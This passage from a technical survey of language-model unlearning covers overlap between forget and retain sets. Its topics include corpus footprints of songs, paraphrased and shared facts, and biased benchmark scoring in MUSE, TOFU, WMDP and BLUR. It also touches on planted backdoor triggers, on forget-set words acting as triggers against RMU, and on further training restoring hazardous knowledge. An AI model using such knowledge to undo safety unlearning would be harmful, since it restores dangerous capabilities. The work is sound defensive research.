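A text with no other source in the data can have a score near 1. A text with many near-copies has a score near 0, because the model gets it right with or without that document. The experiment by Liu and colleagues applies the same comparison to a group of texts. The original models completed 100% of the sequences, which were selected for that reason, and most of the retrained models completed about 40%. The exact copies therefore account for about 60 percentage points, and a method that matches the retrained model can remove only that much.

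A small number of missed examples can preserve an unwanted behaviour. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) studies classifiers trained on data of which 1% had been manipulated. Retraining after deleting 80% of the manipulated examples failed to remove the effect, even though the remaining ones made up only 0.2% of the training data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise notes that a retrained model is not the gold standard in this setting, because the retain set may contain unidentified manipulated examples.

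An approximate method can do better than retraining when some of the data to be forgotten remains in the retained set. Selective synaptic dampening weakens the parameters that matter most for the forget set. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tested it on a planted trigger, a small mark that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. The method removed the trigger's effect when the forget set contained only 10% of the manipulated examples. The trigger is the same in every example, so a small sample is probably enough. However, removing the trigger significantly lowered the model's overall accuracy, and the method failed completely when the manipulation confused two classes with each other.

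### The corpus footprint of a song

Listing every document relevant to a real removal request is difficult. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* uses the term *corpus footprint* for all the passages in the training data that could help a model recite a work. The paper introduces CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 hit songs and 50 books, to test how well a developer can build a usable forget set from the name of a work.

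To measure a footprint, the researchers compute what share of a work's words belong to some run of at least N words that also occurs in the corpus. For a work of m words, this coverage is

coverage(N) = (1/m) · Σ over j of 1(word j is in a matching run of N or more words)

In a collection of text for the later stages of training Olmo 3, Rick Astley's *Never Gonna Give You Up* has 94.2% coverage for runs of 5 words and 56.4% for runs of 25. The matches come from at least 147 documents. Some are lyrics pages, but the words also appear in a Python file on GitHub, a newspaper report about a flash mob, a restaurant review and a programming answer that uses them as filler text. A developer who deleted only the lyrics pages would leave the other matches in the retained data.

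Copies of a text can spread across the web quickly. Morgan Wallen's song *Smile* came out on 31 December 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already contained all of its lyrics in matching 50-word runs. Some of these runs appeared at least 10,000 times.

Parts of a work's footprint can also be older than the work. *Red Terror*, a song by The Weeknd, has about 20% coverage for seven-word runs in a corpus that ends before the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Deleting every copy of the song would leave the poem. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the request, since the songwriter has no obvious claim to the poem's words.

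The 25-word figure is better evidence of copying than the 5-word one. Although 98.6% of the works in CleanSlate share at least one 5-word run with the Olmo text, many of those matches must be ordinary phrases.

The paper also compares the number of matches at each point in a work with the probability that a model recites the text there. The two often peak together, for example in choruses and famous quotations. But choruses are repetitive as well as widely copied, and repetition alone can make text easy to complete. Two models gave high probabilities to parts of *Drive*, another song by The Weeknd, even though it came out after their training data ended. Those parts were nearly identical to the lines just before them in the prompt.

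### Forget sets built by search

CleanSlate then tests whether ordinary search tools can build a good forget set from a footprint. For each of six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers requested the removal of about 50 works that the model could partly recite. They counted a passage as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, assigned a probability of at least 0.001 to the next 100. Unlearning should eliminate the extractable passages of the requested works while preserving those of all other works in the benchmark.

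Two of the forget sets came from BM25, a standard method for ranking documents by shared keywords, and one from an index of exact matches. The fourth consisted of the requested works, cut into the same passages the test uses. The researchers call this an evaluation-aware curator and present it as a check on the test, not a practical method. The table shows the average results with SimNPO.

| Source of the forget set | Cut in extractable passages, requested works | Cut in extractable passages, other works | Change on general benchmarks (points) |
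|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining sample | 21.4% | 23.4% | −0.5 |
| BM25, later-stage text | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.0 |
| Exact matches, later-stage text | 21.6% | 26.2% | −0.4 |
| The requested works | 99.4% | 86.3% | −5.5 |

On average, unlearning with the forget sets built by search removed slightly more of the works the models should have kept than of the requested ones, but results varied widely between models. With the first BM25 set, Olmo-3-32B lost 43.1% of the requested passages and 30.8% of the others, while Olmo-3-7B hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B lost 28.9% of the requested passages and 51.2% of the others.

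The choice of unlearning method contributed more to the failure than the copies that search missed. On three of the smaller models, the researchers reused the first BM25 forget sets with other methods. SimNPO cut recitation of the requested passages by 10.5% and RMU by 32.8%. UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself with a lower score for the correct next token, cut it by 98.2%, so the text found by search was enough to stop the recitation. The effect was not selective, because UNDIAL also cut recitation of passages from other works by 83.5%.

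The forget sets also differed in size. The researchers made the same number of passes over each set, so larger sets led to more updates. The table therefore compares the amount of forget text as well as its source.

The last row also shows that an unlearning method doesn't always need the whole footprint. The evaluation-aware forget sets contained no reviews, code files or reprints, yet almost none of the requested passages remained extractable. Raising the loss on a passage makes the model less likely to produce it, whichever document the model learned it from. Deleting documents and retraining doesn't have this effect, which is why the missed copies mattered so much to Liu and colleagues. However, the benchmark measures extraction immediately after unlearning, and a model later trained on the remaining copies could learn the lyrics again.

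The models mostly kept their knowledge about the works. In five of the six models, accuracy on factual questions about the songs and books started at about 22% to 35% and fell by 1.0 to 6.1 points. In Qwen3-8B, it fell by 21.9 points. As in DUSK, methods that remove a text's wording can leave many of its facts in place.

The paper links the damage to other works with overlap between songs, since the same phrases and documents support many of them. This may be part of the reason, but the retain set may also have contributed. It was WikiText, which contains few song lyrics, so nothing in the training objective protected the models' recall of other songs. SimNPO and UNDIAL may simply have taught the models to stop reciting. The results for Olmo-3-32B fit this explanation, since it lost 97% of its extractable passages from other works but less than one point on the general benchmarks.

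### Facts learned in several wordings

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that facts a model had learned in several wordings tended to be slightly easier to remove than facts it had learned in one, even though the forget set then has more to cover. They fine-tuned models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as their parents, birthplaces and jobs. One version of the data had a single sentence for each fact, and another had three paraphrases. They also used a version of TOFU with the same two options.

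They then removed some of the facts, using either gradient ascent or the task vector method, with no retain set. The forget text was either the original training sentences or newly written ones. As unlearning progressed, they tracked the model's knowledge of the forgotten and retained facts, each as a share of its starting value. They plotted one against the other and used the area under the curve as the score. A score of 0.5 means the model loses both at the same rate, and a score of 1 means it loses the forgotten facts without losing any of the retained ones.

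By their count, the models trained on paraphrases did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons that tested the facts in new wording and in 39 of 48 that used the training sentences. This may be because these models had learned the facts more flexibly. Llama-2-7B gave the right answer in an unfamiliar sentence an average probability of 0.68 after training on paraphrases and 0.47 without them. A model that connects different wordings of a fact may lose all of them when an unlearning method targets one.

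However, the benefit is small, with an average gain of 0.03 on the score described above. The 48 comparisons in new wording come from 24 pairs of runs, each scored in two ways. For the invented people, the gain was about 0.06 when the forget set reused the training sentences and 0.01 when it used new ones. When the training sentences were reused, the models trained on paraphrases also had three forget sentences for each fact instead of one, which could explain most of the difference. On TOFU, the gain with new sentences was 0.05. There is no sign in these results that paraphrases make removal harder, and only weak evidence that they make it easier.

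The results from Wu and colleagues don't contradict the retraining experiments. Liu and colleagues trained new models on data that still contained near-copies, so those models could still learn the text. Wu and colleagues changed a model that had already learned the facts and did not then train it on leftover paraphrases. A paraphrase in the retain set could still protect a fact or restore it.

### Facts that share a passage

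Wu and colleagues found a larger effect when facts to be removed shared a passage with facts to be kept. They combined all the facts about each invented person into a short biography and trained on three versions of it. One biography gives Richard Perry's birthplace, his job as an airline pilot, and the names of his spouse and children. The researchers then tried to remove 100 of the 862 facts, chosen at random, so most biographies probably contained both facts to remove and facts to keep.

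The table averages scores across the three models and two methods. It includes only runs with newly written forget sentences, since Wu and colleagues tested these under all five conditions.

| Training text | Facts to remove | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence for each fact | Random | 0.63 |
| Three paraphrases of each fact | Random | 0.64 |
| Biographies | Random | 0.50 |
| Biographies | All facts about 12 people | 0.55 |
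| Biographies made of separate sentences, one for each fact | Random | 0.61 |

Models trained on ordinary biographies lost retained facts as fast as the target during unlearning. Weaker learning doesn't explain this, because Llama-2-7B gave the right answers an average probability of 0.46 after training on biographies and 0.47 after training on single sentences.

Choosing whole people to forget put each biography entirely in either the forget set or the retain set, and raised the score by about 0.05. The two sets still described related people in similar language. Keeping the random choice but giving each fact its own sentence raised the score by 0.11, almost to the level of the models that had never seen a biography. How closely a passage combines the facts seems to matter more than whether they are in the same document.

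These results suggest that removing only the magnitude from the newspaper's sentence about the earthquake would be difficult, even if the forget set contained no other fact. All the models in this experiment learned the facts in fine-tuning, though, and pretrained knowledge may behave differently.

Wu and colleagues suggest that developers identify likely targets before training and rewrite them as separate sentences. This requires a good guess about future requests. Their example is a public figure's Wikipedia biography, where one celebrity may want family details removed and another may prefer to keep them.

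## How overlap distorts the measured selectivity of removal

Selectivity is the extent to which a method removes the target knowledge while leaving everything else intact. Most benchmarks estimate it with two scores, one on questions about the forget set and one on questions about the retain set. A selective method should lower the first score and leave the second unchanged. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used this design.

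Overlap can distort the comparison in two opposite ways. If questions about the forget set cover facts that are also in the retain set, a model that correctly keeps those facts appears not to have forgotten. A crude method appears selective if the retain questions cover only subjects far from the forget set, because they don't measure damage near the target.

### Correct answers that count as failed forgetting

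Suppose we test whether the model has forgotten the newspaper's article by asking which city had an earthquake on Monday. If the model learned the answer from the encyclopedia but we count it as a memory of the article, we penalise the model for knowledge it should have.

For MUSE, Lee and colleagues average the ROUGE scores of the model's answers. On the News forget questions, the original model scored 63.9 out of 100, and the model retrained without the forget set still scored 33.1. For Books, the scores were 59.4 and 28.9. The benchmark treats lower scores as better, and gradient ascent alone scored 0 on both. On News, its score was 33.1 points below the retrained model's, while the original model's was 30.8 points above it. If the goal is to match the retrained model, gradient ascent did slightly worse on this measure than leaving the original model unchanged.

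The retrained model's score of 33.1 does not measure overlap, though, because the model may know some answers from pretraining, infer others from related articles, or get partial credit for wrong answers that share words with the right ones.

Lu, Niu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of overlap in *WaterDrum* by adding it deliberately. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 8,000 scientific paper abstracts, 400 from each of 20 subject categories, and made one category the forget set. They then retrained the model on the other 19 categories, in some runs adding paraphrases or exact copies of the forget abstracts to the retain set. They did the same with TOFU. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen retain text scores higher than a randomly chosen forget text. A value of 1 means the score separates the two sets perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

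| Added to the retain set | ROUGE, abstracts | ROUGE, TOFU | Truth ratio, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Exact copies | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

All of these models count as perfectly unlearned under the usual definition, because none of them trained on the forget set itself. With exact copies in the retain set, ROUGE no longer distinguishes forgotten text from retained text, even though the copies made up only 5% of the retain set of abstracts. Paraphrases had a clear effect on TOFU but almost none on the abstracts, probably because the rewording there was heavy and ROUGE compares wording.

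Lu and colleagues propose watermarks as a remedy. Each data owner uses a secret key to reword their documents slightly, and a model trained on them reproduces a faint statistical signal in its output. If another owner has the same document, their version is reworded with a different key and leaves a different signal. The watermark score therefore still separated the forget and retain sets when the retain set contained exact copies (0.96 for the abstracts). The method only works if owners mark their text before anyone trains on it. It also tests whether an owner's documents influenced the model, not whether the model knows the facts in them, so it suits a copyright or privacy request better than the removal of a dangerous capability.

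### LUCID's audit of MUSE

The articles and novels in MUSE have no watermarks, so Jiang and colleagues changed the questions instead. Their tool, LUCID, compares the fact triples they had extracted from both sets and removes every forget-set triple that also appears in the retain set, about a third of the total. This leaves 16,912 facts for News and 27,254 for Books. LUCID then gives each remaining triple and its source passage to a language model, which writes questions with reference answers. This produced 69,609 questions for News and 111,855 for Books, or about four per fact. MUSE has about 100 questions for each corpus.

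Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much of each forget set MUSE's questions cover. They counted a triple as covered if both of its entities matched entities in the questions. The subtraction reduced the number of covered facts by 84% for Books, from 2,922 to 473, and by 47% for News, from 193 to 102. Since only a third of all the Books facts were shared, MUSE's Books questions seem to concentrate on facts that the fan wiki repeats. This is plausible, because the questions and the wiki are both likely to deal mostly with the main characters.

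However, the 84% is not the share of MUSE's Books questions that are invalid. About 100 questions cannot test 2,922 separate facts. The count includes any triple that links two matching names, so a question that mentions Harry and Hogwarts covers every extracted relation between them, even those irrelevant to the question. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is lenient. It suggests that many of the Books questions are about shared facts, but it doesn't show how many.

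### The News figures as rates

For News, Jiang and colleagues tested unlearned models on the cleaned questions and on a full set of 126,224 questions that included shared facts. They counted a *memorization case* whenever the model's answer fully reproduced the reference answer (a ROUGE recall of 1). The model unlearned with the task vector method produced 18,166 cases on the full set and 4,853 on the cleaned set.

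The paper reports this as a 73.3% drop in the detection rate, but it compares counts from sets of very different sizes. The actual rates are

full set: 18,166 / 126,224 = 14.4%

cleaned set: 4,853 / 69,609 = 7.0%

Removing the shared facts therefore halves the apparent rate of failure. If the cleaned set is a subset of the full one, the rate among the removed questions is

(18,166 − 4,853) / (126,224 − 69,609) = 13,313 / 56,615 = 23.5%

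On that assumption, the model was more than three times as likely to answer a question about a shared fact as one about a fact that LUCID found only in the forget set.

The assumption is doubtful, because the subtraction removed 7,851 facts, and 56,615 questions would be about 7.2 per removed fact. The prompt that Jiang and colleagues published with an earlier version of the paper allows at most five. The full set also exceeds that limit, averaging 5.1 questions per fact. The tool may have written questions from every passage in which a fact recurs, which would give shared facts more questions, or the researchers may have generated the full set separately. The 23.5% depends on the assumption, but the rates of 14.4% and 7.0% do not.

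The next table gives the same rates for the other methods. The last column again assumes that the cleaned questions are a subset.

| Model | Full set | Cleaned set | Removed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 6.7% | – |
| Task vector | 14.4% | 7.0% | 23.5% |
| NPO + retain training | 12.3% | 6.4% | 19.5% |
| NPO + KL | 10.5% | 5.4% | 16.8% |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 10.5% | 5.3% | 16.9% |

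The pattern is weaker under a looser criterion, in which a second model judges whether the answer means the same as the reference. By that measure, the task vector model's rate was 46.3% on the full set and 34.2% on the cleaned one.

### Which way the error runs

Jiang and colleagues conclude that evaluations ignoring shared facts may greatly overestimate how well unlearning works, but their figures support the opposite conclusion. The test counts each memorization case as a failure to forget, and the rate of these cases is twice as high in the full set, so including shared facts makes unlearning look worse. Elsewhere the paper correctly describes the effect as retained knowledge that the test wrongly flags as a failure.

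The conclusion could still be right, depending on whether one judges a method by its final score or by how far the score has fallen. If a method destroys shared facts, the test records more forgetting, even though the model should have kept those facts. Measuring the fall requires the original model's result on the full set, which the published comparison doesn't include. The task vector model's result can be used instead, because that method apparently removed nothing. On the cleaned set, the task vector model produced slightly more memorization cases than the original model did (4,853 compared with 4,688).

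Compared with the task vector model, gradient ascent with a KL penalty had 24% fewer cases on the cleaned questions and 28% fewer on the removed ones. The reductions were 22% and 28% for NPO with a KL penalty, and 8% and 17% for NPO with retain training. All three methods therefore seem to have lost proportionally more of the shared facts than of the target. If so, measuring the fall in score on the full set counts collateral damage as successful removal, even though using the full set makes the methods' final scores look worse. The calculation depends on the doubtful subset assumption.

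### How far to trust the subtraction

The fact extractor's errors carry over into the audit. The manual check that found many of the triples inaccurate also covered the questions written from them. About 91% of the News questions and 84% of the Books questions were relevant to their fact, and the answers agreed with the source passage at the same rates. The questions are better than the triples because the question writer is also given the passage. But LUCID subtracts triples before the questions are written, so an inaccurate triple can still make it keep or remove the wrong fact.

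The published version counts two facts as the same only if both entities and the relation match exactly. Equivalent facts that are worded differently therefore stay in the cleaned set, which probably still contains many questions that a retrained model could answer. As a result, the task vector model's 7.0% rate may still overestimate how often it fails to forget.

The questions can also cover facts that aren't in the triple, because the prompt allows questions about details that help establish the relation. In the prompt's own example, the model is supposed to use a triple linking Lent to the Greek Orthodox Church to write a question about how long Lent lasts. In the earthquake example, both sources would yield a triple placing the earthquake in Tokyo. LUCID would subtract that triple, along with any question about the magnitude written from it, even though only the newspaper gives the magnitude.

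The published results also include no retrained reference model. Triples that occur in both halves of a news collection probably include general knowledge that Llama-2 learned in pretraining, such as which country a city is in, so some of the high rate on shared facts may not come from the retain set. Running the same questions on a retrained model would show which ones it can answer without the forget set, and would not require matching triples.

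### Retain questions that are too far from the target

Selectivity can also be overstated when the retain questions have little to do with the forget set. Thaker and colleagues showed that a simple filter can then score well on TOFU, where every question-answer pair contains the full name of one invented author. Their filter searches the question and answer for the names of the authors to be forgotten and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a refusal. It blocked every forget question in the 1% and 5% versions of TOFU and 99.7% of them in the 10% version, and it did not change any retained answers. These scores make the filter look almost perfectly selective, even though the underlying model has not unlearned anything.

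Something similar happened by accident with an early version of embedding-corrupted prompts (ECO), a method that trains a classifier to recognise forget questions and then scrambles them before they reach the model. It scored very well on WMDP. The evaluation software introduces each question with a phrase naming its topic, and many retain topics had "college" in their names, such as college biology, while no hazardous topic did. Thaker and colleagues found that the classifier had learned to rely on that word. When they removed the introductory phrase, its accuracy dropped to 37%, worse than guessing.

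*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tests a less extreme version of the problem with a new evaluation called SUITE. Its retain questions range from the target itself to distant topics, and some only resemble the forget questions in wording or sentence structure. The researchers used an existing dataset to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget particular topics, such as the Challenger disaster. The model forgot and retained well on that dataset's own evaluation, but SUITE showed that it had lost knowledge it should have kept and had failed to forget much of the target. Distance from the target explains only part of this gap, because the older evaluation also tested retention on the same questions used in training, which would inflate any method's score.

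### Two questions in one prompt

A user can mention a forgotten subject and a retained one in the same message, but benchmarks usually test them separately. Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions. One prompt combined a request to identify an author born in Astana in 1952, who was in the forget set, with a request to identify an author born in Accra in 1953, who was in the retain set. A retrained model made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals declined both. ECO treated the whole prompt as harmless and answered both, including the question it was supposed to block.

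In BLUR, Hu and colleagues extended this test to four benchmarks. Besides TOFU and WMDP, they used *Who's Harry Potter*, where a model must forget the novels, and RWKU, where it must forget 200 famous people. For Harry Potter, they followed each forget question with a retain question about another fiction series. They measured how much of the original model's answer to the retain question reappeared in the unlearned model's answer. The table shows these scores, out of 100, when the retain question stood alone and when it followed a forget question.

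| Benchmark | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent + KL | NPO | NPO + KL | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 31.1 → 14.2 | 30.3 → 14.7 | 30.2 → 15.1 | 29.6 → 14.0 | 25.6 → 10.4 |
| RWKU | 24.9 → 9.2 | 25.8 → 9.4 | 19.1 → 5.3 | 21.2 → 5.8 | 33.3 → 10.9 |
| WMDP | 23.4 → 5.6 | 28.7 → 8.0 | 18.8 → 5.7 | 19.6 → 3.2 | 33.4 → 10.4 |
| TOFU | 32.3 → 30.8 | 58.6 → 38.4 | 52.3 → 29.9 | 57.2 → 35.9 | 48.4 → 27.7 |

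Hu and colleagues describe the fall on Harry Potter and RWKU as two- to threefold, though for NPO on RWKU it is slightly more than threefold. The exception is gradient ascent on TOFU, whose score hardly changes, which agrees with what Thaker and colleagues found. But that score was already the lowest of the five on single questions, so it had less room to fall.

These falls can't all be due to unlearning. The original model has no score in either condition, because its answers to single questions serve as the reference. It would score close to 100 on single questions by definition, but it could score much lower on joined questions, since a model that answers two questions at once may give shorter or different answers. In one published example, the original model was asked only about Euler's theorem and gave a statement about powers of an integer and a prime number. When the same question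 followed one about cloning a norovirus, the model began a different statement about numbers with several distinct prime factors. That second answer would lose points on the BLUR measure even though no unlearning had taken place. The table shows that joined prompts lower the scores, but without the original model's score on those prompts, we can't tell how much of the fall unlearning caused.

*SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) used a better control, a prompt with two retain questions, and tested ten methods on TOFU. With methods such as gradient ascent and NPO, the model answered a retain question worse next to a forget question than next to another retain question, so the forget question itself lowered performance. This supports the interpretation of Hu and colleagues, at least in direction. By contrast, models trained to reply "I don't know" often refused the second of two retain questions,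 and scored lower on it than on a single forget question. In those cases, the prompt format is enough to cause a failure, which researchers without the control would wrongly attribute to the forgotten subject.

The same study shows how misleading separate scores can be. One method, which trains the model towards uniform guessing on forget questions, scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.72 for retained knowledge on the 1% version of TOFU when the questions came one at a time. For prompts that combine a forget question and a retain question, Jeung and colleagues subtract the average score on the forget question from the average score on the retain question, so 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. On this measure, the same method scored 0.04, and the best of the ten methods scored 0.28.

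Joined questions test a different kind of overlap from the one in MUSE. Only the prompt brings the two facts together, so a model could pass every joined question and still lose all the facts that both sets state. To get closer to real overlap, Hu and colleagues also wrote 50 questions that compare Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how the One Ring and the Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Most answers revealed nothing about Harry Potter, but over 80% scored below 3 for what they said about *The Lord of the Rings*. One unlearned model repeated the question. It is hard to say what a good score would be, because a model with no knowledge of the Elder Wand can't compare it with anything, and Hu and colleagues concede that the ideal answer is unclear.

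### Forget-set words in harmless questions

Thaker and colleagues ran a cleaner test that changed only one wrong answer choice in each question. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge that serves as the retain test for WMDP, and replaced the wrong choice with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is frequent in WMDP's forget set. They left out questions containing "not" or "except", because the new choice might be correct there. The change should make a question slightly easier, since the new choice is usually absurd. The original model's accuracy did generally rise, but the accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU fell by 28 percentage points across MMLU, to little better than guessing. Since both models were tested on the same altered questions, the fall must come from unlearning.

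Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a list of terms from the forget set instead of a single term. The RMU model's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5% for gradient ascent and from 59.6% to 60.2% for SCRUB. RMU's accuracy may have fallen less than in the single-term experiment because many of the listed terms are probably rarer in the forget set than the name of the virus. RMU had the highest accuracy of the three methods on the ordinary questions and the lowest on the altered ones, so the ranking of methods by selectivity depended on whether the retain questions contained a few words from the forget set.

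The difference fits how the methods work. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares forget-set words to the trigger of a planted backdoor, because when they appear in a harmless question they can set off the random activations that RMU trained into the model. Hu and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent and similar methods may even help on the altered questions, because they make the model less likely to choose the inserted term.

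They also found that further training on harmless text could bring back some of the forgotten answers, usually more of them when the text was closer in subject to the forget set.

### Scoring shared facts separately

Making the retain questions closer to the target reduces the second error but can bring back a form of the first. RWKU tests retention on questions about neighbouring knowledge, and Thaker and colleagues note that none of its baseline methods did well on both the targets and their neighbours. RWKU treats the two groups of facts as separate. But if a neighbouring question depends on a forgotten fact, successful unlearning should lower its score, so the lower score is not evidence of damage.

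The alternative is to score shared facts separately, as Jeung and colleagues do in DUSK. The invented scores below show what the forget and retain averages can hide. Half of the forget questions are about facts found only in the forget set, and half are about shared facts. The retain questions cover only facts absent from the forget set. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Forget-only facts | Shared facts | Retain-only facts | Usual forget score | Usual retain score |
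|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 5 | 95 | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Method A | 10 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Method B | 50 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Method C | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Method D | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Methods A, B and C all match the retrained reference on the usual two scores, but they remove different facts. A behaves almost exactly like the reference, B removes about half of everything in the forget set, and C removes the shared facts but keeps the target. Method D ranks first if lower forget scores are better, but it removes every shared fact. A is the best method for removing a document's influence, but D is best if the facts are hazardous and the aim is to remove a capability, because A leaves most of the shared hazard in place.

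Adding shared facts to the retain questions would not solve the problem. If shared facts made up half of those questions, the retain scores of A, B, C and D would be 90, 70, 50 and 45. These scores would show the damage done by C and D, but losing a shared fact would then count as a success in the forget score and a failure in the retain score.

Three-way scoring also requires knowing which facts are shared, and an audit of real text has to identify them by matching, as LUCID does. Suppose the matching misses some restatements, so that a fifth of the questions labelled forget-only are about shared facts. The retrained reference would then score 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 95 = 23% on those labelled questions instead of 5%, and a method that scored the same as the reference would appear to have failed to remove nearly a quarter of the target.

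## Cleaning the two sets by deduplication and semantic filtering

Scoring shared facts separately makes the evaluation fairer, but the forget and retain loss terms still conflict during training. A developer can also try to remove the overlap before unlearning, using the detection tools described earlier. Those tools find matching texts, but the developer still has to decide which of the two to remove.

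### The cleaning procedure

Cheap checks can run on every document, while expensive ones are practical only for the few that remain in doubt. For a forget set and a retain set, that gives six steps:

1. Normalise the text. Give both sets the same character encoding, letter case and spacing, and strip page markup, so that formatting can't hide a copy. Names and numbers have to stay, because two pages may differ only in a date or a dose.
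2. Drop exact copies. Hash every normalised document and look for matches between the sets and within each one, since every extra copy adds weight in training. A search for long repeated runs then finds excerpts quoted inside other documents.
3. Cluster near-duplicates. Link similar documents with MinHash and treat each cluster as one item, so that an article and its reprints end up on the same side. Large clusters need checking, because A can resemble B and B can resemble C when A and C have little in common.
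4. Flag possible restatements. Split the remaining documents into short passages and pick out retain passages that have an embedding close to a forget passage, or that a classifier scores as target content. The threshold should be low, because the next step can reject a false match but can't recover a missed one.
5. Have a language model judge each candidate pair. It should list the facts that both passages state and assess whether the retain passage is an independent source.
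6. Decide what to delete, then check samples by hand from both the deleted and the surviving documents.

If both sets come from one corpus, as in the News half of MUSE, the first three steps should come before the split, so that a random split can't put one version of a story in the forget set and another in the retain set.

### What to delete

In the earlier example, a document is in both a forget set of 100 and a retain set of 1,000, and the two losses have equal weight. Under gradient ascent, the document's net coefficient is −0.009, so training makes the model worse at predicting it. The table shows how each option changes that coefficient and when it makes sense to use it.

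| Option | New coefficient | To remove influence | To remove a capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete from the forget set | +0.001 | Right if the retain text is an independent source | Wrong, because training then reinforces the hazard |
| Delete from the retain set | −0.010 | Right if the retain text is a missed copy | Right |
| Split the document | Varies by passage | Best if only some of its facts are shared | Best if only some of its facts are hazardous |
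| Drop the pair | 0 | Reasonable if the origin of the retain text is unclear | Too weak, because no text targets the hazard |

When the aim is to remove influence, which set to remove text from depends on where the retain text came from. The encyclopedia's entry on the Tokyo earthquake should stay in the retain set, and the facts it supports should be removed from the forget set. Deleting the newspaper's whole article from the forget set would go too far, because the model would then also keep the article's wording and the magnitude. A missed reprint of the article should be moved from the retain set to the forget set rather than discarded, since it gives the unlearning method another version of the text to work on.

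For a capability, anything that teaches the hazardous step has to leave the retain set, including independent sources.

Which deletion matters more depends on the unlearning method. Under gradient ascent, deleting the retain copy changes the coefficient only from −0.009 to −0.010, while deleting the forget copy reverses its sign. Under RMU, deleting the retain copy matters more. With the Zephyr-7B settings and the same two sets, the best activation for a shared document moves less than 1% of the way to the random target. Deleting the forget copy therefore changes very little, but deleting the retain copy lets the activation move the whole way. A developer who uses RMU would gain much more from cleaning the retain set than the forget set.

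### How WMDP separated its sets

Li and colleagues tried to keep hazardous material out of WMDP's biology retain set by excluding the forget-set papers and any others that matched hazardous keywords. Neither rule would catch a review article that summarises a forget-set paper without using those keywords. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that the keyword list and the links between questions and source papers are unpublished, so outsiders can't easily check how often such articles got through.

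Li and colleagues describe a rating filter for the cybersecurity forget set but not for the retain set. To build the forget set, they searched GitHub for about 20 phrases, such as "firewall bypass" and "network sniffing". A language model, Mixtral-8x7B, then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive detail, and they kept those that scored at least 9. The retain set came from six searches, including "operating systems" and "web development". A passage that scored 8 would be left out of the forget set but could still enter the retain set through a search for "systems programming".

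It is unclear how much hazardous content these rules left behind. The best-known evidence comes from *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, where unlearning with WMDP's own retain sets nearly failed. But that test reused the settings from the WikiText experiments, including a retain weight of 1,200, so a lower weight might have worked better. In one partial success, applying the method at layer 7 reduced accuracy on the hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43.5% to 33.3%, while general knowledge fell by only half a point.

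Li and colleagues took a model that had unlearned cybersecurity, trained it further on cybersecurity text, and found that it recovered its accuracy on the hazardous questions. They identify the training data as the retain set in the body of the paper, which would suggest a leak, but as the forget set in the figure caption. Even recovery after training on the retain set would not prove a leak, because O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on WikiText quickly undid circuit breaking, another method that disrupts activations on hazardous text.

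Later work has often avoided the subject-specific retain sets altogether. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, for example, still pairs WMDP's forget sets with WikiText.

### Keyword and classifier filtering in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most detailed test of semantic filtering. They wanted a model that had never learned the kind of biology that WMDP covers, so they filtered the data before training one from scratch. Finding hazardous documents in a mostly harmless corpus is much like finding forget-set material that has leaked into a retain set.

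Their filter has two stages. To build the first, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, then kept the 6,178 terms that were specific enough to hazardous papers. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to the second stage. About 92% of the documents in the main training corpus passed without further review.

The second stage is a classifier based on ModernBERT, a small language model. Hazardous facts can appear outside scientific papers, so O'Brien and colleagues also trained the classifier on versions of the papers that another model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The classifier gives each chunk of a document a score between 0 and 1 and rejects the document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, a very low threshold. A version with a threshold of 0.5 removed only 0.94% of the main corpus. Building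 and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material in a final phase. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. Adding the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

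The table shows accuracy in percent. For the hazardous multiple-choice test, O'Brien and colleagues left out 405 WMDP questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In the "separate answers" test, the model scores each answer without seeing the others. Guessing gives 25% on both tests.

| Main phase | Final phase | Hazardous, multiple choice | Hazardous, separate answers | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
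|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
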